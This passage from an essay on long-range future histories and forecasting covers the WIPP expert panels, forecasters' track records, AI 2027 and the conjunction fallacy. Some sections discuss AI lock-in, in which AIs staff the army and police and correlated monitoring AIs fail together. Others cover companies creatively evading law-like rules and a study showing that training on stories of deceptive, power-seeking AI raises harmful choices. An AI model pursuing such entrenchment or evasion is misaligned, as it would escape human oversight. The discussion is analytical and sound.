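Limits of this kind are of little use for predicting particular events, but they are relevant to the long-run trajectory of civilisation. Baum and colleagues divide trajectories into four types (status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and astronomical) and conclude that the status quo is unlikely to persist into the distant future. They give particular weight to long-term astronomical processes, such as the slow brightening of the Sun, which will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. But this will take hundreds of millions of years,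 so it makes no difference to a timeline of 10,000 years.

Over this shorter period, there are better reasons to doubt that the status quo will last. People are used to growth, but the calculation above shows that it has to slow down a great deal. Risk also accumulates. If a disaster that ends civilisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through 10,000 years is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If the yearly risk is 0.01 per cent, the chance rises to 37 per cent. For an even chance, the risk has to average about 0.007 per cent a year.

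Nobody knows the real figure, and it will not stay the same for 10,000 years. The calculation is still useful for judging a timeline. If civilisation survives that long in a story, its people have been lucky, made their world very safe, or spread so far apart that no single disaster can reach them all. Orion's Arm relies on the last explanation after its early catastrophes.

The four classes are so broad that the real future will almost certainly fall into one or more of them, which makes the framework hard to refute but not very informative as a forecast. Baum and colleagues instead want to use it to make long-term trajectories a field of scientific and ethical study, and they think some present actions may change which trajectory civilisation follows.

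Anders Sandberg, who helped build Orion's Arm in its first years, described one mixture of these classes in a 2022 article for The Conversation about the next million years. He expects humanity to split into several species, as some people enhance themselves generation after generation and others refuse and call themselves the real humans. He thinks most minds will eventually be software, because a given amount of matter and sunlight can support many more software minds than human bodies.

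In Sandberg's picture of the year one million, people who look more or less like us still exist, but in smaller numbers than now. Much of the Earth has gone back to wilderness, and robots look after a few cultural sites. Trillions of artificial minds run on computers under silicon canopies in the Sahara. Their data centres once threatened to overheat the planet, so most of the centres now orbit the Sun as part of a Dyson sphere, a vast collection of structures that captures a star's energy. Sandberg compares the remaining humans to the Amish, whose way of life the surrounding United States makes possible and protects. If biological humans die out, he thinks the most likely reason, apart from today's obvious dangers, is a lack of tolerance and binding contracts between them and the posthuman species.

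Sandberg's reasoning about efficiency is better evidence than his details, such as the canopies in the Sahara, which help the reader picture the result. The reasoning depends only on minds needing energy and software minds needing less of it, so it would hold whatever those minds thought about. Oddly, his Dyson sphere is still growing after a million years. If energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, people would use all of the Sun's output in about 3,100 years. For the sphere to remain unfinished after a million years, average growth would have to be less than about 0.003 per cent a year. His software minds must have stopped expanding for most of that time, and he does not say why.

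### Could digital minds make a society permanent?

Institutions have always changed in the end. Rulers die, their successors want something else, officials reinterpret old laws, soldiers disobey, and rivals invade. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work a human can, could remove all of these causes of change. The argument goes roughly like this:

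1. Computers can store a record of a group's values in many places, compare the copies and repair any errors.
2. The record can contain more than a written constitution. It can include AIs, or even emulations of the founders, that later officials can consult about cases nobody foresaw.
3. The AIs that carry out the rules do not grow old. If one of them starts to want something different, the others can replace it with an earlier copy.
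4. These AIs can staff the government, the police and the army, so the institution no longer depends on people's obedience.
5. If the institution already dominates the world, no rival is strong enough to overthrow it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions, and possibly trillions, of years. They leave open whether anyone will do this.

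Keeping several copies of a record and repairing them regularly can make it far more likely to survive. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1 in 10,000 chance of corruption each year. A single copy has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. If there are five copies, and every year a computer restores any damaged copy to match the majority, the record is lost only if at least three copies fail in the same year. The chance of that happening in 10,000 years is about one in ten million.

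The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, and this may be the weakest point in the argument. If all five copies run the same software, one flaw or one successful attack could corrupt them together. Similarly, if the AIs that watch each other for changes of mind were all trained in the same way, they might all make the same mistake and fail to notice it.

The institution must also keep working in conditions its founders never imagined. Two faithful copies of a founder could answer a new question differently. Replacing an AI with an earlier copy removes what it has learned since then along with any unwanted goals it has acquired, so an institution that did this often might become incompetent. A colony 1,000 light-years away would wait 2,000 years for an answer from the institution, which would therefore have to send out complete copies of itself and rely on them never to diverge.

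These objections show that lock-in would be harder to achieve than storing a file, but not that it is impossible. The argument for lock-in also depends on one group first gaining control, with AIs that reliably do what the group wants. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that reliability.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) include lock-in among several challenges that may arrive very quickly. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the project to build one, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would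 have led to a much riskier course. People might therefore choose in a hurry institutions that last for ages.

Lock-in would make the far future easier to predict in one respect. The laws of a society in the year 12,000 would normally be impossible to guess, but if a group had made its values permanent in the twenty-first century, its founding documents would be a good guide to them. The longest-lasting parts of a future history would then depend mostly on its first century, which is also the part whose plausibility readers can best judge.

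### Vinge's opaque wall

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, was much more doubtful that anyone could describe what follows superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that such intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that people would have to discard their models beyond that point. He thought writers of hard science fiction had been the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their job was to work out what technology might do. They had once set their most extravagant ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ended in something unknowable quite soon.

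Such a wall might exist because predicting a mind's choices can require matching its ability. Anyone who could always predict a chess grandmaster's next move could play as well as the grandmaster. Similarly, a writer would need to think as well as a mind far greater than any human's to invent its actual plans. The writer can say that the mind has a brilliant plan, or describe the plan's results, but any plan spelled out in the story is one that a human devised.

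Vinge distinguished "weakly" superhuman minds, which are like human minds but run faster, from "strongly" superhuman ones, which are better in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Hanson's ems are weakly superhuman, so it still makes sense to apply economics to them, at least at first. The archailects of Orion's Arm are strongly superhuman. If Vinge is right, no contributor can know what they would want or plan, so the detailed politics of their empires is guesswork.

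But several kinds of claim are left:

- A superintelligence still has to obey the laws of physics, so the limits on speed and energy hold for it.
- Someone who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict that the grandmaster will beat a beginner. A writer can likewise argue that much weaker minds would lose a conflict, without knowing how.
- Writers can describe what life might be like for the humans who remain, as Orion's Arm often does.
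- Writers can describe futures in which nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

Vinge (2005) discussed the last possibility in a talk to computer scientists, giving as an example his own novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, which is set thousands of years after hardware and software have stopped improving. He described the Singularity as one scenario among others.

In 1993 Vinge also speculated a little about what lay past the point where he thought prediction failed. He reasoned that strongly superhuman minds could probably copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than by speech. Ideas of good and evil that assume separate, unchanging minds might then no longer fit. This is a guess about how such minds would be built, and very little about what they would do can be inferred from it.

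The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick (2012) goes further, asking whether there might be no human history at all after such a change, and so no set of possible histories for fiction or futurism to model. If so, the later parts of every timeline in which AI advances quickly would be worthless as history. That conclusion seems too strong, since even a future without people would have a first century, a use of energy and a rate of expansion, and we can reason about these. The wall is a good reason to distrust motives and plots, especially where a story depends on a superintelligence making a particular choice.

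### The official stories about New Mexico

In 1990 the United States government needed to consider what might happen over the next 10,000 years. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is a repository for waste from the nuclear weapons programme, in a salt bed 655 metres under the desert near Carlsbad, New Mexico. A 1985 Environmental Protection Agency rule limited how much radioactive material could escape over 10,000 years. A court struck down the relevant part of the rule in 1987, but the Department of Energy and New Mexico agreed to keep following it.

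Calculations indicated that the salt would hold the waste for at least 50,000 years if nobody disturbed it. The main danger was that people who did not know about the waste would dig or drill into it. No experiment could measure how likely this was, so Sandia National Laboratories, which did research for the project, asked a panel of experts. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes the result.

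Sandia's staff asked 71 people and organisations for names and received 126. Seventy of the people named were interested, and three university professors chose sixteen of them. The sixteen formed four teams of four, one from around Boston, one from the Southwest and two from Washington. Each team mixed disciplines. The Southwest team, for example, consisted of a decision analyst, a geographer, a physical scientist who had become a social scientist, and Gregory Benford, an astrophysicist who also writes science fiction.

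The experts toured the site and had some training in estimating probabilities. Over the next two months, each spent about two weeks working out possible futures. At a second meeting, specialists in decision analysis questioned them and turned their beliefs into numbers.

The Boston team worked in two directions. For its "generic" futures it started with something that could damage the repository, such as a borehole, and asked what sort of society would cause it. For its "point" futures it imagined particular societies in detail and followed them forward. There were ten of these stories, and the team knew that none was likely to happen as written. Four of them give an idea of the range:

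- **Buried treasure, 2091.** New Mexico has left the United States and joined Mexico, and the records about WIPP are lost. A legend survives that the Americans poured a fortune into a hole near Carlsbad. Treasure hunters find the warning markers, decide that somebody is trying to scare off thieves, and dig.
- **Global illiteracy, 2991.** People talk to computers and have forgotten how to read. A foreign empire that rules North America sets prisoners to mine at the site. Neither the prisoners nor their guards can understand the markers.
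- **Virus impairs computerised people, 11991.** Humanlike robots with feelings do nearly all the work and are campaigning for legal rights. A computer virus makes some of them drill compulsively, and they go straight past the markers.
- **Nickey Nuke, 11991.** Nobody digs, because a museum, a theme park and a cartoon character have kept the memory of the waste alive for ten thousand years.

The team gave rough probabilities for the parts of each story. It thought New Mexico's secession very unlikely, but gave a middling chance that people would lose their records of WIPP in some way. It rated the probability of something like computerised people "very high to certain", and thought a robot virus that led to drilling at WIPP very unlikely. The separate estimates help distinguish the parts of a story that matter from the details that make it vivid. The treasure-hunter story depends on lost records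 and a tempting rumour, both of which could come about in many ways even if New Mexico never secedes.

The stories also led to practical suggestions. After the story about illiteracy, the team asked whether markers could play sounds and show pictures when people approached. In another story, the commander of a damaged spaceship steers for the site because it is clear of buildings. He sees a strange pattern of earth but does not understand it, which raises the question of whether a marker should make sense from the air. Engineers might have missed both ideas if they had pictured only a curious person reading a stone.

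The Southwest team complained that earlier proposals for markers had assumed a reader much like a twentieth-century archaeologist. The team divided the future into three periods and compared each with an equal stretch of the past. Some countries have lasted 225 years, so the team thought extrapolation might be somewhat useful for the first century after the government stopped guarding the site. Almost no political institution has survived for about a thousand years, although the Catholic Church has. Ten thousand years ago people were only beginning to farm, and the team thought it could probably predict the next ten thousand years no better than those farmers could have predicted the present.

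Its report discusses mining robots that might break into the repository without recognising a danger that does not affect them. In a short scene by Craig Kirkwood, the decision analyst, a band of fugitives reaches a pyramid covered with mushroom clouds and writhing figures. Their luck improves there, and their chief wonders whether to settle under the pyramid's protection.

### The numbers, and what became of them

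To estimate a probability, each team broke the question into parts. One of the Washington teams put the chance of rising resource prices in the first 200 years at 70 per cent. It gave a 40 per cent chance of drilling for gas if prices rose and 20 per cent if they did not. The overall chance of drilling was therefore 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 34 per cent. But drillers could get onto the site only if the government had lost effective control of it. The team gave that a 20 per cent chance, which reduced the figure to 6.8 per cent. A well in the area could still miss the waste, and the final estimate for hitting it was about 1 per cent.

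Hora and colleagues list results for many kinds of event, including these:

| Team | Event | Approximate chance of at least one in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Drilling for oil and gas | 3.7% |
| Boston | Archaeological dig that reaches the waste | 3.2% |
| Boston | Reopening WIPP to store more waste, with a release | 49% |
| Southwest | Drilling and excavation | 6.9% |
| Washington A | Exploring for and extracting resources | 20% |
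| Washington A | Tunnelling and intrusion by machines | 16% |
| Washington B | Drilling for oil and gas | 1.0% |
| Washington B | Archaeological or scientific dig that reaches the waste | 3.0% |

The teams' figures were not combined into one number because the teams had defined the events differently. In its own report, the Southwest team put the chance of any accidental intrusion at between 1 and 25 per cent.

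Precise figures sometimes hid large disagreements. The Boston team's four members estimated the chance that people 3,000 to 10,000 years from now would still know exactly what was at WIPP, assuming their technology was advanced. They answered 85, 20, 20 and 0 per cent, and the analysis used the average, 31.25 per cent. Three members' estimates for wells that inject industrial waste underground implied chances of 82, 29 and 1 per cent of hitting the repository. Nobody will be able to check these estimates for a very long time, so there is no good way to tell which expert to believe.

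The teams agreed more about politics. All of them doubted that the United States would control the site for all 10,000 years, and the Washington team that analysed the gas drilling put the chance of effective government control after the first 200 years at 33 per cent. The experts were thinking of governments run by humans, which seldom last, so their doubts do not settle whether an institution run by digital minds could last longer.

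Bernard Cohen, a physicist on the Boston team, used long-run extrapolation to argue against spending much on the problem. He wrote in an appendix that money had earned at least 3 per cent a year above inflation for the past 5,000 years. A dollar put aside now, he argued, would grow to about $6 trillion in a thousand years and could save millions of lives, far more than the same dollar spent on making WIPP safer. But his assumption fails when applied to the past. A dollar invested at 3 per cent 5,000 years ago would now be worth about 10⁶⁴ dollars. No such fund exists, so either that return was not available throughout the period or every such fund was lost.

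Hora and colleagues thought the teams' descriptions of possible futures were probably more valuable than their probability estimates, and wrote that "predicting what the future will be is folly". The descriptions went to a second group of experts, who worked on designing the markers. Two of the four teams had gone beyond their instructions and recommended that the government consider leaving the site unmarked, because markers might attract people. This advice was hard to follow because the rule called for the most permanent markers practicable.

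The rule also restricted the use of the other findings. It treated drilling as the worst accident analysts had to consider, so they could leave out mining and other intrusions that might be more severe. Tierney's *Probability of Intrusion by Exploratory Drilling at the WIPP Site* called drilling a credible way for radioactive material to escape. According to *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments*, the Department of Energy chose to predict the rate of intrusion from expert judgement. The experts made estimates about future societies and about whether markers would survive and deter people, and these estimates produced a rate that changed over time.

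In 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency issued new criteria for WIPP, which required analysts to assume that human society would stay as it was when they prepared their application. They had to base the rate of future drilling on the previous hundred years of records for the surrounding region. This replaced the teams' varied futures with a status quo that hardly anyone on the panel had expected, but it gave the agency a drilling rate that others could check. The repository opened in 1999. In a presentation on its safety over 10,000 years, Sandia National Laboratories (2020) still listed accidental human intrusion as the main way radioactive material could escape.

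## How often were earlier future histories right, and which of their ideas were taken up?

Nobody can yet check the WIPP experts' stories about the year 11991, but enough time has passed to check many older predictions. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research graded hundreds by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Excluding unclear cases, 44 per cent of Asimov's long-range predictions came true, 47 per cent of Clarke's and 32 per cent of Heinlein's. Arb took all the predictions from the writers' essays, non-fiction books and interviews, so the figures show how well such writers predict, and only indirectly how far to trust their stories.

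A story can also be useful even if the events in it never happen. The physicist Freeman Dyson and the roboticist Hans Moravec both named works of fiction as sources of ideas that they then developed.

### How Arb graded the predictions

Karnofsky commissioned a study to test a common objection to long-range forecasting, that past futurists did badly and people remember only the lucky ones. He describes it in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He chose the three writers because people call them the "Big Three", without first comparing them with other candidates. They were famous for entertaining readers, so he was not selecting for successful forecasts. He did have a stake in the answer, because he was co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had been arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history.

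Arb collected 475 files, covering about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and searched them for predictions by computer and by hand. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. Graders marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in a third category for ambiguous cases and near misses. They also scored its difficulty from 1, for something people generally knew already, to 5, for something no existing trend suggested. They separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture. The work took about eight weeks.

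The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Subtracting the predictions about technology alone from the total gives the figures for the economy and culture.

| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 23 | 129 | 19 |
| Wrong | 29 | 148 | 41 |
| Ambiguous or near miss | 14 | 48 | 7 |
| Hit rate, leaving out ambiguous cases | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Hit rate on technology alone | 73% | 51% | 41% |
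| Hit rate on effects on the economy and culture | 32% | 40% | 19% |
| Hit rate on difficult predictions (4 or 5) | 48% | 58% | 6% |

Some of the successes are impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. He also expected people to study documents and read books on their phone screens. But he expected ground vehicles to increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, but he also expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Many of Heinlein's successes were easy predictions, such as that nobody would invent time travel.

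All three writers did worse on society than on technology. The samples are small, especially Asimov's, but a Scientific American report card on his 1964 predictions describes the same weakness. Asimov expected large solar power stations in the desert, which were delayed by economic and political obstacles. He also expected a worldwide campaign for birth control, but opposition to contraception remained strong. This weakness matters for far-future timelines because many of their entries are laws, wars, migrations and changes of government.

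Scientific American concludes that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science-fiction writers imagine. AI may be an exception. Orion's Arm dates the first AI of roughly human ability to 2059, which already looks late.

### Is a hit rate of 45 per cent good?

Karnofsky thinks the record is fine. He found Asimov impressive, Heinlein poor and Clarke somewhere in between, and concluded that futurists as a group are mediocre but not hopeless. A hit rate near 50 per cent is more impressive for these predictions than for coin tosses, because a prediction like Asimov's about phone screens could have been wrong in many ways. No standard exists for how many such predictions a sensible person should get right, so Karnofsky read them and judged for himself how hard they were.

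If every ambiguous case or near miss counts as wrong, Asimov's success rate drops to 35 per cent, Clarke's to 40 and Heinlein's to 28. Vagueness is a bigger problem. Arb noted that hardly any of the predictions gave a year by which a particular technology would pass a measurable level. One passage that Arb marked as right is a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to enjoy. Another is a suggestion that people "may well" make full use of computers to encourage creativity. Neither could have turned out wrong, so a strict grader would leave them out.

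The choice of method matters even more for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who published predictions in 1999 for the years 2009 and 2019. Volunteers later graded both sets on a five-point scale from true to false. For 2009, true or weakly true predictions were about as common as false or weakly false ones. For 2019, false or weakly false ones were almost three times as common. Karnofsky calls this record between "mediocre" and "fine". However, the 2019 totals add up all the volunteers' marks, and the volunteers chose which predictions to mark. Averaging the marks for each prediction instead gives only 3 true predictions out of 105, and at least 32 false ones.

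Karnofsky also cites an assessment that judged about 45 per cent of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser thought that Kahn and Wiener had been 90 to 95 per cent sure of their forecasts, and so were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that overconfident people can still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. That is true, but someone who has to act on the predictions also needs to know which ones are likely to be right.

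Karnofsky's larger argument is that modern forecasts of AI deserve more trust than the Big Three's casual remarks, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them, surveyed experts and stated probabilities. But the forecasts still depend on numbers that nobody knows. In one of the models behind them, the probability of AI that transforms the world by 2100 ranges from 34 to 88 per cent, depending mainly on how much cheaper computing becomes. AI has since advanced fast enough to support Karnofsky's view that people should take the subject seriously, but Clarke's hit rate adds little support.

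### Moravec's computers arrived on time and his robots did not

Moravec was right about computing power but wrong about much of what would follow from it, even though he worked on robots at Carnegie Mellon University and knew the field well.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) used the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system, to estimate how much computing power would match a human brain. By comparing the retina with computer vision programs, he estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations per second to do the same job. He thought a whole brain would need ten thousand times as many. Computing power had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, and if that continued, an ordinary personal computer would match a human brain in less than fifty years.

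He then described four generations of general-purpose robot, giving their computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

| Period | Computing power | What the robots would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Move around buildings, handle everyday objects, and cook or weed a lawn with the right program |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Learn from success, failure and spoken praise |
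| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | Practise tasks in simulation and imitate people |
| 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 MIPS | Reason about the world as well as a human |

Computers have kept to this schedule or beaten it. An Intel desktop processor ran at about 2,000 MIPS in 1999 and another at about 80,000 in 2008, while a high-end AMD desktop processor passed two million in 2020. MIPS figures for different designs are not strictly comparable, but these differences are too large for that to matter much.

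Robots developed more slowly than Moravec expected. By 2010 people could buy a robot that vacuumed the floor, but not one that could also cook a meal. He thought second-generation robots might become the largest industry on Earth, but they had not done so by 2020.

Moravec had already noticed that seeing and moving were harder to automate than reasoning. In 1994 a desk-sized computer could play chess at grandmaster level, but no robot could see and grasp the pieces as well as an average person. He explained that our ancestors had spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, but perhaps less than a hundred thousand reasoning abstractly, so we are bad at chess and find it hard. He expected reasoning programs to be well beyond humans in about forty years, a forecast that now looks good or even cautious.

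His hardware forecast was accurate, but he was wrong about how machines would acquire general intelligence. He thought robotics would make the fastest progress on the hardest problems, by adding animal-like abilities a few at a time. He thought directly imitating nervous systems would be very slow. The most capable AIs of 2026 are artificial neural networks, loosely inspired by brain cells, that learned mostly from text and have no bodies.

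His talk then becomes a far-future timeline. Around 2050, taxes on fully automated companies pay for everyone to retire. People who want to become much more than human must give up their legal rights and leave Earth, with enough money to set up a home in space. After 2100 they and some former companies turn into "Exes", superintelligences that trade, merge and sometimes eat one another. Moravec gives reasons for all this, but the growth of computing power supports very little of it.

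Only 26 of the thousand years covered by Stableford and Langford's *The Third Millennium* (1985) have passed. Two of its technologies, AI and self-driving cars, already exist. Both were familiar ideas in 1985, so Arb's graders would probably not have rated them as very difficult predictions. Fusion power stations do not yet supply the public with electricity. Nobody has mined the asteroid Ceres and no earthquake has sunk Japan, but there is still time for both to happen.

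### The record of AI 2027

Writers whose scenarios cover only a few years can check them sooner. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years. In it, AI takes over the work of programmers early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group attached numbers to many of the events so that it could check them later.

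In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives a score of 1 to anything that moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 to anything that moved half as fast. It puts overall progress at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A simple average of all 15 predictions gave 75 per cent, but seven of them concerned computing hardware, and the project did not want one subject to dominate.

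The individual results varied a great deal:

- On a test of repairing real software, AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 per cent.
- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company.
- The leading company reached a value of $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
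- The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The authors judged the real lead to be two months at most.

Most of the scenario's descriptions also proved accurate. AI agents appeared, attracted few ordinary users, and became much more important to programmers. The authors admit that some of these predictions were easy. For example, the scenario's account of how companies train AI to follow written principles was already true when they published it.

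They used the overall score, 65 per cent of the story's pace, to move its dates. In the story, the rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence began in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At the slower pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the rise would begin around the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. Because they expected growth in computing and staff to slow down, they then moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Two of them had later personal forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

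By April, Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent. Part of this increase came from dropping some older predictions, including the mid-2025 software tests on which the scenario had done badly. The project praised the scenario's early 2026 section, on automated coding. It judged the mid-2026 section more of a miss, because China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects or made computing power a top priority. Like the Big Three, the project had predicted technology better than politics.

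The largest change came in November. METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. On that measure, the real world was five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 per cent.

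They therefore changed their forecasts sharply. All now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50 per cent chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

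The February and November comparisons measure different things, so they don't show that overall progress jumped from 65 per cent of the predicted pace to more than 100. METR also gave a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Even so, the scenario has got the order of events mostly right, but its writers have moved their dates back and forth by a year or more within a few months.

### What this record says about stories set centuries ahead

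The forecasts in AI 2027 can be corrected every few months, but someone who writes an entry for 2405 will get no such correction. Arb's study covers longer-range forecasts, but mostly over decades, and Kurzweil's results suggest that accuracy can fall quickly even between ten and twenty years.

A future history also has to get a chain of events right, whereas Arb graded each prediction separately. If a writer has a 45 per cent chance of being right about each event, and the events are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.45 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 3,000. But good writers try to make each event follow from the one before. That improves the odds for later events if the early ones are right, but it also means that one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

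Orion's Arm may already contain such a mistake. More than two centuries pass between its first AI of roughly human ability and its first superhuman minds. During that time people divide into new species, settle the solar system and argue over the rights of uploads. If Lifland and colleagues are even roughly right, this gap could last only a few years, and most of those events would either never happen or happen in a world that superintelligences already dominated. The later empires of Orion's Arm develop from those events, so changing the dates would not fix the problem.

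### Ideas that scientists took from fiction

A story's resemblance to a later invention does not show that the inventor read it, because two people can get the same idea from the same science. A scientist naming the story as a source is much better evidence.

In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), advanced civilisations surround their stars with devices that trap light, until the whole galaxy grows dimmer. Freeman Dyson argued in a short paper in *Science* in 1960 that a civilisation with growing energy needs might eventually surround its star in this way. In his memoir *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), he wrote that he had taken the idea from Stapledon and that people had wrongly credited him with it.

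Dyson added a prediction to the novel's idea that astronomers could test. A civilisation must eventually release the energy it captures as heat, so a star hidden in this way should be faint in visible light but bright in infrared. Astronomers have since searched infrared surveys for such stars. Other people named the structure a Dyson sphere, and Anders Sandberg included one in his description of the Earth a million years from now.

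Moravec borrowed from Asimov's fiction to propose a way of controlling automated companies, which he expected to become more intelligent than the people they served. Asimov's Laws of Robotics, in order of priority, forbid a robot to harm a human, require it to obey orders, and require it to protect itself. Moravec proposed building "an elaborate analog" of these laws into the companies' software so that the companies would not want to cheat. The analog might consist of all of corporate law, together with human rights and rules against monopolies.

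He did not think this would work perfectly. The companies might find creative interpretations of their laws, so people would need time to adjust the wording. Law-abiding companies would also have a built-in duty to act together against any that went wrong. Far from Earth, where no human voters could supervise them, companies would rewrite themselves and the laws would matter less. AI companies today also write documents that set out goals and rules for their models. These resemble Asimov's idea too, but that is not evidence that the AI companies got it from him.

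Vinge's case is less clear because he was a scientist as well as a novelist. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people travel into the distant future and find that everyone else disappeared in the twenty-third century, possibly in a technological singularity. When he presented the idea to researchers in 1993, he credited the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion". The basic mechanism therefore came from a scientist. Fiction contributed the idea of an "opaque wall" across the future, because novelists were the first to notice that they struggled to imagine what would happen after that point.

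Sandberg was already studying computer models of the brain when he joined Orion's Arm, eight years before he and Bostrom published their 2008 study of brain emulation. He received his doctorate in 2003. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the fiction led to the research, and he may have contributed more neuroscience to Orion's Arm than he learned from it.

### Fiction as training text

Stories about AI can now affect AI without any scientist reading them. Language models learn to predict enormous amounts of text, which teaches them to imitate many writers and characters. If much of the text about AI describes machines that deceive people or seize power, a model might learn that AIs behave this way, and do the same when told that it is an AI.

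Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this possibility in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Some models were trained on extra computer-written documents in which AIs behaved badly, and others on extra documents in which AIs behaved well. The researchers then gave the models situations in which an AI had to choose what to do, and counted how often the models picked the harmful or dishonest option.

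Extra documents about badly behaved AIs made the models choose such options more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AIs had a larger effect, reducing the rate from 45 to 9 per cent. The researchers then trained the models further to act as helpful assistants, as AI companies do. This reduced the differences but did not remove them.

Because the researchers controlled the text given to each model, this is good evidence that the documents caused the change. It is weaker evidence about the fiction that people read and write, because the documents were made for the experiment and the study did not separate the effect of stories from that of other writing about AI. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and they were tested on choosing answers to questions rather than carrying out long tasks. The effect of a future history such as Orion's Arm would be harder to predict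 than that of either set of documents, since some of its AIs protect humans and others abandon them.

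## Does a detailed story about the future improve judgement or distort it?

Suppose a timeline has ten steps, and each step is 80 per cent likely if the ones before it have happened. A reader may find every step convincing, but the chance that the whole timeline comes true is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 per cent. An eleventh step of the same kind lowers the chance to below 9 per cent, even if it makes the story clearer and more exciting.

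Readers can make the opposite mistake and underestimate outcomes that could happen in many ways. Suppose a treaty between humans and AIs could break down for any of ten unrelated reasons, each with a 7 per cent chance. A story about any one of these breakdowns would seem far-fetched, but the chance of at least one happening is about 52 per cent. A timeline follows a single route to each outcome, so readers can overestimate the chance of that route and overlook the others.

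### How an added cause changes an estimate

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied the "conjunction fallacy", the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Their best-known example is about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second description can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Even so, 85 per cent of the students chose it, because it sounded more like Linda. In a similar test, 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same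 mistake.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested stories about the future. In April 1982 they asked 245 undergraduates to estimate the chances of events in 1983. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts and many of whom had used scenarios in their work. In each group, some people saw only an outcome, while others saw the same outcome with a possible cause.

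| Who estimated | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
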